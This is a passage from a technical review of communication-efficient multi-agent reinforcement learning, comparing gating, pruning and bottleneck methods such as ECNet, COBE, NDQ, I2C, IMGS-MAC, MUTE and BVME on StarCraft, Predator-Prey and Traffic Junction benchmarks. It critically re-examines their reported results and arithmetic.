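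Vijay and colleagues used two remedies in ECNet. First, they removed the penalty from half of the training episodes and added a flag to each agent's observation to mark which kind of episode it is in. The gates can stay open in the episodes without the penalty, so receivers learn what the messages mean. Messages then have a benefit that can offset the penalty in the other episodes. Second, they repeated the last message whenever no new one arrived. The receiver doesn't have to remember the message, and silence comes to mean that the old message still holds.

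The penalty-free episodes consistently raised the receivers' return in a test game called Secret, and without them CommNet with Gumbel-Softmax gates stopped communicating. In Predator-Prey, TarMAC with Gumbel-Softmax gates learned the task only with repeated messages, but CommNet did better without repetition.

### The Secret game

Five agents act for 20 steps, each choosing among 20 actions at every step. One action is the secret, which only one agent knows, and every agent that picks it earns a point for that step. Messages arrive one step late, so a receiver has to guess on the first step and can expect a return of at most 19.05. A single broadcast at the start, which uses four links, is enough to reach that maximum if the receivers remember the message.

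For this game, then, we know a budget at which nothing need be lost. The penalised teams came close to it, and some went below:

| Architecture and gates | λ | Links used by the secret-holder | Links used by each receiver | Receiver's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no gates | 0 | 76 | 76 | 18.98 |
| TarMAC, no gates | 0 | 76 | 76 | 18.35 |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid, no gates | 0 | 76 | 76 | 17.93 |
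| TarMAC-Sigmoid, free gates as in IC3Net | 0 | 64 | 46 | 18.08 |
| CommNet, REINFORCE | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.04 | 15.50 |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid, REINFORCE | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0 | 17.12 |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid, Gumbel-Softmax | 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 12.68 |
| TarMAC, Gumbel-Softmax | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0 | 4.58 |

When opening a gate carried no penalty, receivers that had no information about the secret still used more than half of their links. Even a small penalty per message almost stopped them from sending, which is the correct behavior in this game.

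Vijay and colleagues say the penalised TarMAC-Sigmoid team with REINFORCE gates performs on a par with earlier methods. The drop from 17.93 to 17.12 is within the spread between runs, though CommNet without gates scored nearly two points higher. Receivers earned a lower return in all six penalised configurations than with the same architecture without gates. With Gumbel-Softmax gates, TarMAC's secret-holder used an average of 1.8 links. A broadcast uses four links, so the secret-holder must have sent nothing in more than half of the episodes.

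The team with 6.5 links fell short of 19.05 even though it had more communication than a perfect team needs, so the shortfall came from imperfect learning and not from the size of its budget.

### Predator-Prey with ten agents

The main test has ten predators on a 20×20 grid. Each sees only the neighbouring cells, and an episode lasts up to 80 steps. It succeeds only if all ten are on the prey at the same time. Without messages, 14% of episodes succeeded. The other results appear below as success rates, with the number of messages per agent per episode in brackets:

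| Gates and penalty | CommNet | TarMAC | TarMAC-Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates, λ = 0 | 0.79 (711) | 0.81 (711) | 0.66 (711) |
| Gumbel-Softmax, λ = 0.001 | 0.50 (89) | 0.83 (182) | 0.47 (188) |
| Gumbel-Softmax, λ = 0.01 | 0.59 (25) | 0.21 (7) | 0.38 (44) |
| REINFORCE, λ = 0.005 | 0.30 (60) | 0.66 (72) | 0.50 (32) |
| REINFORCE, λ = 0.1 | 0.37 (6) | 0.31 (4) | 0.32 (3) |

A broadcast counts as nine messages, one per teammate, so 711 messages equal 79 steps of broadcasting. The best penalised team's 182 messages equal about 20 broadcasts per agent. With the larger penalty, TarMAC's agents broadcast less than once per episode, and success fell to 0.21.

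Vijay and colleagues say they can cut communication by 75% "without any loss of performance". This result comes from one of twelve penalised configurations, and the other eleven all had lower success than the same architecture without a penalty. In the one exception, success was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.81 without it. That difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so the penalty probably didn't improve success. The result does show that at least three quarters of TarMAC's messages were unnecessary.

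These runs don't show the best success rate CommNet can reach for a given number of messages. With Gumbel-Softmax gates, CommNet succeeded more often under the larger penalty (0.59) than under the smaller (0.50), with less than a third of the messages. With REINFORCE, it also succeeded more often under the larger penalty (0.37 with 6 messages, against 0.30 with 60), though those runs varied a lot. In both cases the return was also higher under the larger penalty, so training with the smaller penalty did not find a better policy that CommNet could evidently learn.

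The best result at each level of communication still gives a lower bound on the frontier: 0.14 with no messages, 0.32 with 3, 0.37 with 6, 0.59 with 25, 0.66 with 72 and 0.83 with 182. These results suggest a steady trade-off, but better training could raise any of them.

The size of the performance loss also depends on the measure. With 96% fewer messages (25 instead of 711), CommNet's average return was only about 3% lower (44.0 instead of 45.3), but its success rate was lower by a quarter. Return gives credit for each predator that arrives, while success requires all ten to arrive.

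Vijay and colleagues also tested gates that open separately for each teammate, in a game with three pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent knows a secret that changes every five steps, and only its partner needs to know it. The best team learned to link each informed agent only to its partner. TarMAC's agents with Gumbel-Softmax gates sent no messages, yet receivers earned 11.97 points, whereas guessing among five actions for 20 steps would earn 4 on average. The message counts and the returns therefore probably cover different episodes, perhaps because the returns include episodes without a message penalty.

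### What random gates can do

A learned gate reduces the number of messages and chooses when to send them. A random-gate control, which drops messages at random at the same rate, separates these two effects. If it performs as well as the learned gate, choosing when to send messages added nothing.

The idea goes back at least to *Message-Dropout* (2019), a training technique that randomly hides teammates' messages from each agent. *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compares its own system, ETC-Net, with a version of this technique. In the task, two agents must each reach a destination that only the other can see, and the destinations sometimes move.

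ETC-Net avoids the collapse into silence by training in two stages. Hu and colleagues first trained the messages and the actions with every message delivered. They then froze both and trained only the gate, with a penalty that rose automatically when agents sent more than a set limit and fell when they sent less. The gate compares the current message with the last one sent, and receivers keep using the old message until a new one arrives. When Hu and colleagues replaced these old messages with zeros, the agents drifted towards sending at every step.

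Hu and colleagues calculated that a bandwidth of 170 bits per second would let agents send about 50% of the time. The calculation appears to mix units, measuring the channel in bits but the messages' entropy in natural-logarithm units. In consistent units, the limit would be about 35%. This doesn't affect the comparison with rival methods, because they were all set to the same rate. ETC-Net finished in 16.50 steps while sending 46% of the time, compared with 16.20 steps with full communication and 35.09 with random dropping.

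Vijay and colleagues trained their own random gates on this task, with very different results:

| System | Share of steps with a message | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 1.00 | 14.80 |
| Random gate | 0.50 | 18.65 |
| ETC-Net | 0.46 | 16.50 |
| Random gate | 0.30 | 22.17 |
| ECNet, Gumbel-Softmax, λ = 0.1 | 0.30 | 18.72 |
| ECNet, REINFORCE, λ = 0.2 | 0.29 | 16.35 |
| ECNet, REINFORCE, λ = 0.4 | 0.16 | 17.85 |
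| Random gate | 0.15 | 29.40 |

Random sending at about the same rate took 35.09 steps in Hu and colleagues' paper and 18.65 in ECNet's. The likely reason is that ECNet's receivers reuse the last message, whereas a dropped message in Hu and colleagues' version probably left a blank. Destinations seldom move, so an old message is usually still correct. Random sending is therefore a fair control only if its receivers have the same memory as those in the system being tested.

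Vijay and colleagues conclude that random dropping could replace ETC-Net's learned gate. This seems too strong, because agents with their random gate took almost four more steps than agents with full communication, while agents with ETC-Net took only 0.3 more than with its own full version. Hu and colleagues also ran ETC-Net with messages at 24% and 14% of steps and report that it stayed near its best performance, but Vijay and colleagues compare ECNet only with the 46% run.

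The random control is most informative at low communication rates. At a rate of about 0.3, ECNet, which used REINFORCE to learn when to send, took nearly six fewer steps than random sending. At about 0.15, it took over eleven fewer. A random gate loses little when half the messages are redundant, but much more when the remaining messages have to carry nearly all the useful information. Even so, ECNet's best run on this task took about 10% more steps than CommNet, which uses full communication.

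### Choosing the price

A designer who charges for messages has to find a suitable λ. Vijay and colleagues tuned it for each experiment until they got the levels of communication and performance they wanted. The useful range can be narrow. In the toy problem from *Learning what to say and how precisely*, an ideal code needs only 1.81 bits. The agents used about 110 bits more than this when λ was low. When λ was 0.008 or above, they used fewer bits than the ideal code needs, and their performance dropped.

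If designers set a communication budget instead, they still have to keep agents within it. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) compares a fixed penalty on the squared excess over the budget with a multiplier that adapts during training. Agents missed the budget by an average of 8% with the fixed penalty and less than 2% with the adaptive multiplier, but the multiplier needed more careful tuning.

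### COBE's estimated frontier

Lin and colleagues designed COBE so that nobody has to choose a penalty or a budget. Each agent has a gate for every teammate, and an open gate sends an encoding of the action that the agent intends to take. Training repeats the following steps:

1. At each time step, record the average probability of sending over all links. Record also the critic's estimate of future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
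2. Sort these points into 6 to 20 bins by their level of communication, discard bins with fewer than 5% of the points, and average the rest.
3. Keep each bin average unless another has at least as much value with no more communication, and is strictly better on one of the two. The remaining averages form the estimated frontier.
4. Find the point, other than the two ends, where the frontier bends most sharply. If there are fewer than three points, take the one with the highest value.
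5. Adjust the gates to bring communication closer to the level at that point.

They compared COBE with five other systems. I2C, in which agents request messages from chosen teammates, and TarMAC were the strongest rivals overall. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better, and the brackets show the share of links used:

| Task | COBE | I2C | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents covering seven landmarks | −6.2 (39%) | −7.3 (66%) | −8.5 (100%) |
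| Predator-Prey, seven against three | −7.2 (38%) | −9.5 (72%) | −8.7 (100%) |
| Traffic Junction, medium | −2.8 (33%) | −3.2 (48%) | −3.1 (100%) |
| Traffic Junction, hard | −3.7 (36%) | −4.1 (55%) | −4.7 (100%) |

COBE has the best reward and the lowest communication in every row, though on medium Traffic Junction its lead over TarMAC is within the spread between runs. The systems differ in what their messages contain as well as when they send them, and sharing intended actions may be more useful than sharing what TarMAC's agents send. Testing a COBE team with all links open, and another with random gates at the same rate, would separate the effect of content from the effect of timing, but Lin and colleagues include neither.

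COBE can beat other systems on both reward and communication and still face a trade-off between the two. Within COBE, more communication mostly went with more reward. Steering the predators towards the high-reward end of the estimated frontier raised both their reward and their use of links, while steering them towards the low-communication end lowered their reward to −8.1 and their use of links to 28%. The middle point gave about the same reward as the bend, −7.3, with 47% of links.

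The sharpest bend, where COBE's rule stops, isn't always a sensible place to stop. The formula uses the absolute size of the bend, so it can also select a point where the success rate starts to rise faster. On the small frontier where zero, one and two bits gave success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, one bit is the only interior point. The rule would stop there, although the second bit adds 0.5 to the success rate and the first adds only 0.25.

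The adjustment in step 5 is also less selective than the phrase "cost-benefit" suggests. Its loss is the squared distance between the current point and the target point, but Lin and colleagues block any gradient through the value. What remains for the gates to learn from is this:

```
average of (communication at step t − target level)²
```

This loss does not measure which messages are useful. It also penalises variation over time. Suppose the target is 20%, and a team uses 80% of links in a quarter of the steps and none in the rest. It averages 20%, but its loss is 0.12, while a team that uses 20% of links at every step has a loss of zero. If COBE's gates learn when a message matters, they must learn it from the task reward, through the differentiable channel between sender and receiver. The published equations do not make clear whether that signal reaches the gates.

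### Good states and useful silence

COBE may also estimate its frontier poorly, because it uses single time steps as points when a frontier should compare whole policies. The critic's estimate at a time step depends mostly on the situation the agents are in, so silence can look valuable when the situation would have been good anyway.

Agents that have to spread out over landmarks might use 80% of links for the first 10 steps, when the critic's value is 0.3, and 10% for the next 30, when they have settled and the value is 0.9. The second point has a higher value and less communication, so it is the only one left on the estimated frontier. COBE would then set the target at 10% and push down communication in the opening steps too, although those early messages may be why the agents found their landmarks. The opposite error could occur with predators that send many messages when they are close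 to the prey, since messages would look valuable because being close is valuable in itself.

*Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025) defines its frontier over whole policies and uses the frontier's slope as the value of communication. This avoids the problem, because a policy's average return includes both the early messages and their later benefits.

Another approach is to experiment on the messages themselves. In *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication*, Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues (2026) simulated a road crossing where one sender can pass separate pieces of information to four receivers. They delivered random selections of this information before each receiver acted and trained a model to predict the effect. Random delivery kept particular messages from systematically coinciding with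 good situations, which ordinary records of what agents sent and what followed can't rule out. Even so, the model correctly predicted whether a piece of information would help or harm in only 68.4% of the cases where it made a noticeable difference. Dehghani and colleagues also found that sending everything wasn't always best, since their receivers had fixed policies and could react badly to some information.

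COBE's own results only partly address the worry. In Predator-Prey, the teams that Lin and colleagues steered towards the high-value end of the estimated frontier earned more than those at the low-communication end, so the estimate was at least right about the direction. But where more messages help, any rule that picked a higher rate would have passed this test, so it is weak evidence about whether the bend is in the right place. Lin and colleagues didn't run the same test on the landmark task, where the worry is greatest because they report that agents go quiet after settling.

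On the landmark task, COBE clearly beat a team with a fixed budget of almost the same size, so the target rate can't explain COBE's advantage. The difference could come from COBE's moving target during training, the extra randomness it gives the gates early on, or something else in the set-up. Training COBE with the target fixed at 39% from the start, and everything else unchanged, would show whether the estimated frontier contributes anything.

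## Dropping messages that change nothing

Another way to send fewer messages is to let agents communicate freely during training and then remove the messages they don't need. Because removal starts only after the agents have learned a shared code, it can't prevent them from developing one. It is hard to tell which messages the team can do without.

### StarCraft battles with short-sighted units

Many of these experiments use StarCraft II, a computer game about building and commanding armies. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, uses only the game's battles. Each agent controls one unit, and the team wins if it kills every enemy unit before time runs out. The game's built-in program controls the enemy. Scenario names describe the armies, so 2s3z has two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side.

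Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization*, added messages to QMIX, a method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a central network combines the estimates during training. Their system, NDQ, shapes its messages during training so that most are easy to drop later. In the StarCraft tests a message from agent *i* to agent *j* has three numbers. A network sets the mean μ of each number, and the program adds random noise with a variance of 1. Training then maximises two terms for every receiver:

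```
I(A_j ; M_ij | T_j, other messages to j)  −  β · H(M_ij)
```

The first term is the information the message carries about *j*'s choice of action, beyond what *j* can tell from its own history *T_j* and its other messages. The second is the message's entropy, weighted by β. Computing either exactly is impractical, so Wang and colleagues optimise bounds on them. The entropy bound is a penalty of βμ²/2 on each number. Numbers that don't help a receiver choose an action therefore drift towards zero. After training, the program drops the numbers with means nearest zero, and receivers fill the gaps with zeros.

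A game with three sensors in a row illustrates the result. One target is always present in the first area, and another appears in the second area half the time. Locating a target takes two sensors, and every scan loses the team 5 points. Sensor 1 can't see the second area, so without messages it wastes a scan whenever sensor 2 turns to the second target. QMIX, which sends no messages, averaged 12.5 points per step out of a possible 15. With β at 0.001, NDQ learned to send only a single number, from sensor 3 to sensor 1. Only one of the six sender-receiver pairs was therefore in use, which explains why the team lost nothing when Wang and colleagues cut 80% of the messages. With β at 0.00001, sensor 2 also sent sensor 1 the information that sensor 3 was already sending, and with β at 1, no messages remained.

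For StarCraft, Wang and colleagues reduced the sight range from 9 to 2 and picked six maps that demand close coordination. In one, a scout called an Overseer has found four enemy Reapers, and two Roaches must come from elsewhere to kill them. In another, an Overseer guides ten Banelings to a single enemy. Cutting 80% of the messages barely changed win rates, but cutting all of them made win rates collapse. NDQ also beat QMIX, which they trained from scratch without a channel, so the collapse didn't happen just because zeros replaced the messages and the network hadn't seen such input in training.

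Much of the saving comes from the maps themselves, because the baseline has every unit constantly report to every other one, and many of those messages are unnecessary. A team of one Overseer and ten Banelings has 110 sender-receiver pairs. Wang and colleagues note that the Banelings can keep silent, which leaves ten useful pairs, so the team could drop 91% of its messages without any loss. In a team of one Overseer and two Roaches, two of the six pairs are useful, and after an 80% cut the Overseer could still reach both Roaches at 60% of the steps.

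Wang and colleagues also describe the learned messages as one or two "bits". Each "bit" is a real number, such as 5.24, not a binary digit, so these counts aren't comparable with bit counts in information theory.

They made the same 80% cut to a combination of TarMAC and QMIX, dropping the messages with the smallest attention weights, and performance fell significantly. Attention weights are a poor guide to which messages a team can drop, because if ten messages have roughly equal weights, the eight smallest make up nearly 80% of what the receiver takes in. TarMAC's agents also hadn't been trained to handle missing messages. In the Predator-Prey experiments with a communication penalty, a TarMAC team kept its success rate with a quarter of its messages. The StarCraft comparison therefore supports preparing messages for removal during training, but it is weak evidence about how many messages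 TarMAC needs.

### Asking only when unsure

*Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) used a simpler test of whether a message matters. In its system, VBC, a message contains a correction for each action, which the receiver adds to its own estimate of how good that action is. If all the corrections are nearly equal, the best action stays the same. VBC adds the variance of the corrections to the training loss, so they stay nearly equal unless a difference between them improves the team's estimates.

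After training, an agent compares the values of its two best actions. If the gap exceeds a threshold, as with values of 3.8 and 1.6 and a threshold of 1, the agent acts alone. Otherwise it broadcasts a request, and only teammates whose corrections have a high variance reply.

On six StarCraft maps with the usual sight range of 9, between 4% and 36% of agent pairs communicated at an average step under VBC. The range for SchedNet was 33% to 67%, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the difference as 2 to 10 times less traffic. But they chose how much SchedNet communicated, mostly setting it close to half the team, and a different setting would have given a different ratio. Their comparison with full communication is more useful. VBC won about as often as the same network trained without the variance penalty or the thresholds, or more often on some maps.

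### Predicting which teammates matter

I2C, introduced in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), selects teammates instead of messages. It uses a trained critic, which estimates the value of the team's joint action, to calculate agent *i*'s action probabilities when *i* knows what everyone else is doing and when it doesn't know what *j* is doing. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, I2C treats *j* as relevant to *i* at that moment. A small network learns to predict this from what *i* can see, and *i* requests messages only from the teammates the network selects.

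They tested I2C with seven agents that have to occupy seven landmarks. Each agent sees its three nearest teammates and can contact only those:

| Communication | Reward | Landmarks occupied |
|---|---|---|
| I2C | −0.73 ± 0.20 | 6.13 |
| All visible teammates | −1.08 ± 0.22 | 4.69 |
| Random choice, at about I2C's rate | −1.30 ± 0.48 | 4.79 |
| None | −1.26 ± 0.26 | 4.25 |

I2C's communication rate rose above 80% early in the episode, while agents were settling who goes where, and fell to about 10% by the end. In the random-gate control, random messages at the same rate did no better than silence, so the choice of teammate matters. I2C also did better than contacting everyone in view. This is one of the clearer cases of a restriction on communication helping learning, although it rests on three training runs.

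In Traffic Junction, Ding and colleagues used the same idea to switch TarMAC's messages on and off. On the medium level, message traffic fell by 34% and success was 97.9%, compared with 97.6% for TarMAC alone. On the hard level, message traffic fell by 37% and success was 92.2%, compared with 89.2%. They tested each system on 10,000 episodes, which is enough to rule out chance in the test episodes as the cause of the three-point gap on the hard level, though random variation in training could still explain it.

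### Listing null messages

Karten and colleagues wanted messages they could remove without any further training. Their system, IMGS-MAC, works in four steps:

1. Train the team with every gate open. Besides choosing an action, each agent has to reconstruct what all the agents observe from its own state and the messages it receives. The reconstruction error is part of the training loss, which pushes agents to send informative messages.
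2. Run the trained team and measure how much the reward changes when a particular message is missing.
3. If the change is below about 0.001, put the message on a list of null messages, and block it from then on.
4. To go below the budget this gives, train the gates for a short time with a penalty for exceeding the new budget.

The third step gives the lossless budget. The figures below are shares of full traffic, averaged over trained teams, with the standard deviation:

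| Task | Messages | IMGS-MAC | Figure quoted for I2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, easy | continuous | 0.61 ± 0.19 | – |
| Traffic Junction, hard | continuous | 0.46 ± 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Traffic Junction, easy | discrete | 0.815 ± 0.005 | – |
| Traffic Junction, medium | discrete | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Predator-Prey, hard | continuous | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Predator-Prey, hard | discrete | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.48 |

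At these budgets, Karten and colleagues report the same success as with full communication. With smaller budgets, success falls gradually toward that of a team with no messages.

The I2C figures are the traffic that Ding and colleagues reported at their chosen thresholds, such as 63% after a cut of 37%. They are not lossless budgets, and nobody checked whether I2C could have gone lower. The Predator-Prey figures also come from different games. I2C's game had three moving prey, and its 48% is a share of the three teammates that each predator could contact. As a share of all six teammates, it would be 24%, the same as IMGS-MAC's figure. The games are too different for that match to mean much, but the table isn't enough to conclude that IMGS-MAC needs half as many messages.

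### How lossless is "lossless"?

On hard Traffic Junction, the average over ten training runs is 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A team one standard deviation below the average could manage with about 21% of its messages, while a team one standard deviation above would need 71%. Limiting the second team to 46% would probably reduce its success. A designer can therefore use the average to predict what this training method will produce, but not to determine how much communication the crossing requires.

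The test for null messages uses a threshold of 0.001, which is only meaningful if the test replays the same situations with and without the message. At 10 points per collision, one extra collision in 500 episodes changes the average reward per episode by 0.02, twenty times the threshold.

Testing messages one at a time can also go wrong when two of them carry the same information. In the sensor game with a small β, sensors 2 and 3 both messaged sensor 1 about the second target. Removing either message alone would change nothing, so a one-at-a-time test would list both as null, but blocking both would bring back the wasted scans. Karten and colleagues report a related limitation, that after they block some null messages, others turn out to be removable. The result therefore depends on the order of removal, and their budgets may not be the lowest possible even for the same team.

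The paper's own counts of null messages also don't account for the savings. In hard Traffic Junction with continuous messages, only 3% of the messages that IMGS-MAC sent were null, so blocking them would leave a budget of 0.97, not 0.46. The same gap appears in all six settings, where null messages make up 3% to 30% of traffic but the budgets imply cuts of 19% to 76%. Perhaps the counts describe the teams after a first round of blocking. Karten's (2023) master's thesis, *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams*, repeats both sets of numbers without resolving the discrepancy.

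How strictly one reads "no loss" makes a large difference too. In an earlier system called Enforcers, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, first trained agents with open gates and then penalised them for straying from a budget. They used discrete messages and averaged three training runs:

| Easy: share of messages sent | Easy: success | Medium: share of messages sent | Medium: success |
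|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99.3% | 1.00 | 95.9% |
| 0.78 | 98.6% | 0.68 | 94.6% |
| 0.59 | 98.0% | 0.45 | 94.7% |
| 0.28 | 98.3% | 0.26 | 93.1% |
| 0.20 | 95.9% | – | – |

On the easy level, the team could drop 72% of its messages and lose one percentage point of success. IMGS-MAC's lossless budget for discrete messages on that level is 0.815, a saving of only 19%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because retraining lets agents adapt their remaining messages and blocking does not. Still, a designer who can accept one more failure in a hundred episodes might save far more than 19%. On the medium level, losing about three percentage points of success raises the failure rate by about two-thirds, from 4.1% to 6.9%.

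### Removing messages one situation at a time

*MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer method that avoids some of these problems. It trains a team without any limit on communication, then estimates the value of each message in the situation where an agent sends it. The estimate is the difference between the team's predicted future reward with the message and with the message hidden from its receivers. Since testing every message separately takes a lot of computation, *MUTE* trains a second network to predict all the values at once.

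MUTE then retrains the agents with two goals: to shrink low-value messages towards zero, and to keep each agent's estimates of its actions close to those of the original team. The second goal discourages dropping both copies of a duplicated message, because once one copy starts to shrink, dropping the other would change the receivers' estimates. Zuo and colleagues report that MUTE removes 80% to 90% of traffic, and up to 99% in some cases, with performance comparable to that of leading methods.

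They also object to the goals of earlier systems. NDQ rewards a message for being informative about the receiver's action, but a misleading message that turns a good choice into a bad one is also informative in that sense. The objection is only partly right about NDQ, because its message network also learns from the team's reward. It also applies to I2C, which measures how much a teammate affects a decision but not whether the effect is good.

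Zuo and colleagues argue for removing messages after training, partly because teams trained with less communication performed much worse in a trial on NDQ's map with two Roaches. Those teams trained for one million steps, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 20 million. The trial shows that a restricted channel slows early learning, but the restricted teams might have caught up with more training.

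MUTE has a proven but loose limit on how much return it can lose. The limit multiplies the errors by 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for a typical γ of 0.99. If the value estimates are off by 0.01 and the agents drop ten messages per step, this part of the limit alone allows a loss of 10 points. The evidence that MUTE preserves performance therefore comes from its experiments, and how convincing these are depends on whether the tasks needed communication.

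### Winning without looking

There is good reason to doubt this for the original StarCraft battles. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that knew only their own identity number and how many steps had passed. With MAPPO, a standard training method, they won as often as agents with normal observations on 2s3z, 3s5z and two other maps. Across two training methods, they failed completely on only four maps. The original battles start with the same units in nearly the same places, so a team can memorise a sequence of moves and repeat it.

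Agents can win on 2s3z without seeing the enemy, so a well-trained team could probably drop all its messages there without losing performance. VBC's traffic on that map was 4%, compared with SchedNet's 60%, but both teams may have been sending messages that a better-trained team could do without. VBC beat the non-communicating methods it was compared with on all six of its maps, so messages helped with the training methods of 2019. Ellis and colleagues note that later methods reached nearly perfect win rates on most SMAC maps, where agents have no explicit communication channel. Messages can make up for weak training, so savings measured on a weak team may be a poor guide to how much communication the task needs.

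The criticism applies less to VBC's result on 6h_vs_8z, in which six Hydralisks face eight Zealots. The memorising agents failed there, and VBC had its highest traffic, 36%. But the memorising agents had no observations, so their failure shows only that agents need their own. Messages are necessary only if one agent sees something that another needs and can't work out from its own view. Ellis and colleagues call this meaningful partial observability, and they found little of it in SMAC because units see further than they can shoot and start close together.

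NDQ's maps are much better tests of communication. Agents have a short sight range, their starting positions are often random, and on two of the maps only the Overseer can observe where the enemy is. Zuo and colleagues test MUTE on these maps, which they call SMAC-Communication, as well as on the original battles and newer ones.

Ellis and colleagues built a replacement, SMACv2, with random teams and starting positions, and memorised moves failed on every map they tried. Randomness alone doesn't make messages necessary, so they added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it afterwards. In the recommended setting, that enemy stays invisible to everyone else. Teams then struggled to reach modest win rates, while teams whose members could all see the enemy came close to solving some maps. The gap gives a rough idea of how much messages could help, and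 a claim that dropping messages doesn't hurt performance needs such an estimate alongside it.

Researchers also need to check whether agents can succeed without messages in Traffic Junction and Predator-Prey. Ding and colleagues found that cars in Traffic Junction with even one cell of vision could avoid collisions without messages, so they made the cars blind. Karten and colleagues also made the cars blind, and they acknowledge that Predator-Prey doesn't strictly require communication.

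Recent audits suggest that the weakness is common. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 scenarios, including maps from both versions of SMAC, and found that agents without memory did as well as agents with memory in more than half. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that agents with no observations at all still earned substantial returns in some settings of MaBrax, another set of tasks. Neither result rules out a use for messages, since an agent that needs no memory may still lack information its teammate can see. Testing whether messages help requires the comparison Lowe and colleagues recommend, between a communicating team and a silent team trained just as carefully.

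## Making each message smaller

Gates and pruning reduce the number of messages, but a team can also make each message smaller. The simplest way is to narrow the message vector, for example from 30 numbers to 5. Two studies from 2026 found that teams do worse when designers do only this. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to the compression, because an ordinary narrow layer gives designers no control over what it discards. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to designs in which an agent's message is also the vector it uses to choose its own actions.

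### Narrow vectors in StarCraft

Duan and colleagues trained two existing systems on StarCraft battles and cut message size from 30% to 5% of observation size. The systems were DICG, which links every pair of agents, and GACG, which learns a sparser network. Both did worse with smaller messages, and GACG's performance fell more.

Their explanation is that each link in a sparse network has to carry more of what its receiver needs, whereas a receiver in a dense network can piece together the same information from many short messages. This is plausible, but DICG and GACG differ in more than the number of links. Removing links from one system while keeping everything else unchanged would be a cleaner test.

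The loss also seems modest. Duan and colleagues measured it as the area between learning curves, which counts slow learning as well as a lower final win rate. They report that their system, BVME, finished 5% to 10% above GACG at the 5% size on two maps, 3s5z and 8m_vs_9m. Since BVME won 91.6% of battles on the first map and 84.1% on the second, GACG must have won roughly 82% to 87% and 74% to 80%. At the 30% size, GACG won 86.8% and 78.8%. Shrinking the vector from the 30% size to the 5% size therefore lowered GACG's final win rate by about five percentage points at most.

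Agents hardly need messages on one of these maps, 3s5z. In *RAVEN*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two systems on it without communication. QMIX won 86.4% of battles, and QPLEX, another method of combining agents' value estimates, won 96.5%. Ellis and colleagues had already found that agents could win on this map without seeing the enemy. Results on 3s5z can therefore show that a change in the message vector helps or hurts training, but not how much information the team has to exchange.

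### Penalising information

BVME adds a penalty to GACG. In place of a fixed message, a network produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the vector, and the program draws the number at random from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread. Training then penalises the distribution for differing from a fixed one, called the prior, which has mean 0 and spread σ₀ whatever the agents observe. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero only when two distributions are identical:

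```
penalty = ½ · Σ [ (σ² + μ²)/σ0² − 1 + ln(σ0²/σ²) ]
```

The sum runs over the numbers in the vector, and the result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

If every message came from the prior, messages would be unrelated to observations and would carry no information. More generally, the information that a message *M* carries about the sender's input *H* is the average KL between the distribution of messages for a particular input and the overall distribution of messages. The overall distribution is hard to calculate, so the penalty uses the prior instead. That substitution can only raise the figure:

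```
average penalty = I(H; M) + KL(overall messages ‖ prior)  ≥  I(H; M)
```

*Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He et al., 2019) derived the same bound for IMAC, an early system that applied the information bottleneck to learned messages. The bottleneck is a training objective that keeps the information in a message that is about the task and penalises the rest.

For a number with a mean of 5 and a spread of 1, the penalty under a prior spread of 0.1 is ½ × (26/0.01 − 1 − 4.6), or about 1,297 nats. Under a prior spread of 1, it is ½ × (26 − 1), or 12.5 nats. Duan and colleagues give 2,599 and 25 because they leave out the factor of ½ and the logarithm (the 4.6 in the first formula).

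These values are upper limits on average information and can be far above the actual amount. If the mean were always 5 and the spread always 1, whatever the agents observed, the message would carry no information but would still incur the penalty. A small prior spread doesn't necessarily restrict information either. Dividing the whole message by ten gives a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, which brings the penalty under the tighter prior back to 12.5 nats, and the receiver can recover the original message by multiplying by ten.

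BVME prevents this by setting a minimum spread. In the settings listed in its appendix, σ can't fall below about 0.08 and the prior spread is at most 0.02, so no message can match the prior. With a prior spread of 0.01, each number has a penalty of at least 31 nats even if it carries no information. Training can still reduce the penalty by shrinking the means, but small means are hard to distinguish through the noise. The penalty therefore pushes the network to save its larger means for information that improves the team's results.

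After training, BVME removes the noise and uses the means directly. The penalty shaped what the network learned, but it no longer limits the number of bits in a message.

### What the penalty achieved

Win rates at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

| System | Vector size, share of observation | 3s5z | 8m_vs_9m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACG | 30% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| GACG with BVME | 10% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
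| GACG with BVME | 7.5% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| GACG with BVME | 5% | 91.6% | 84.1% |
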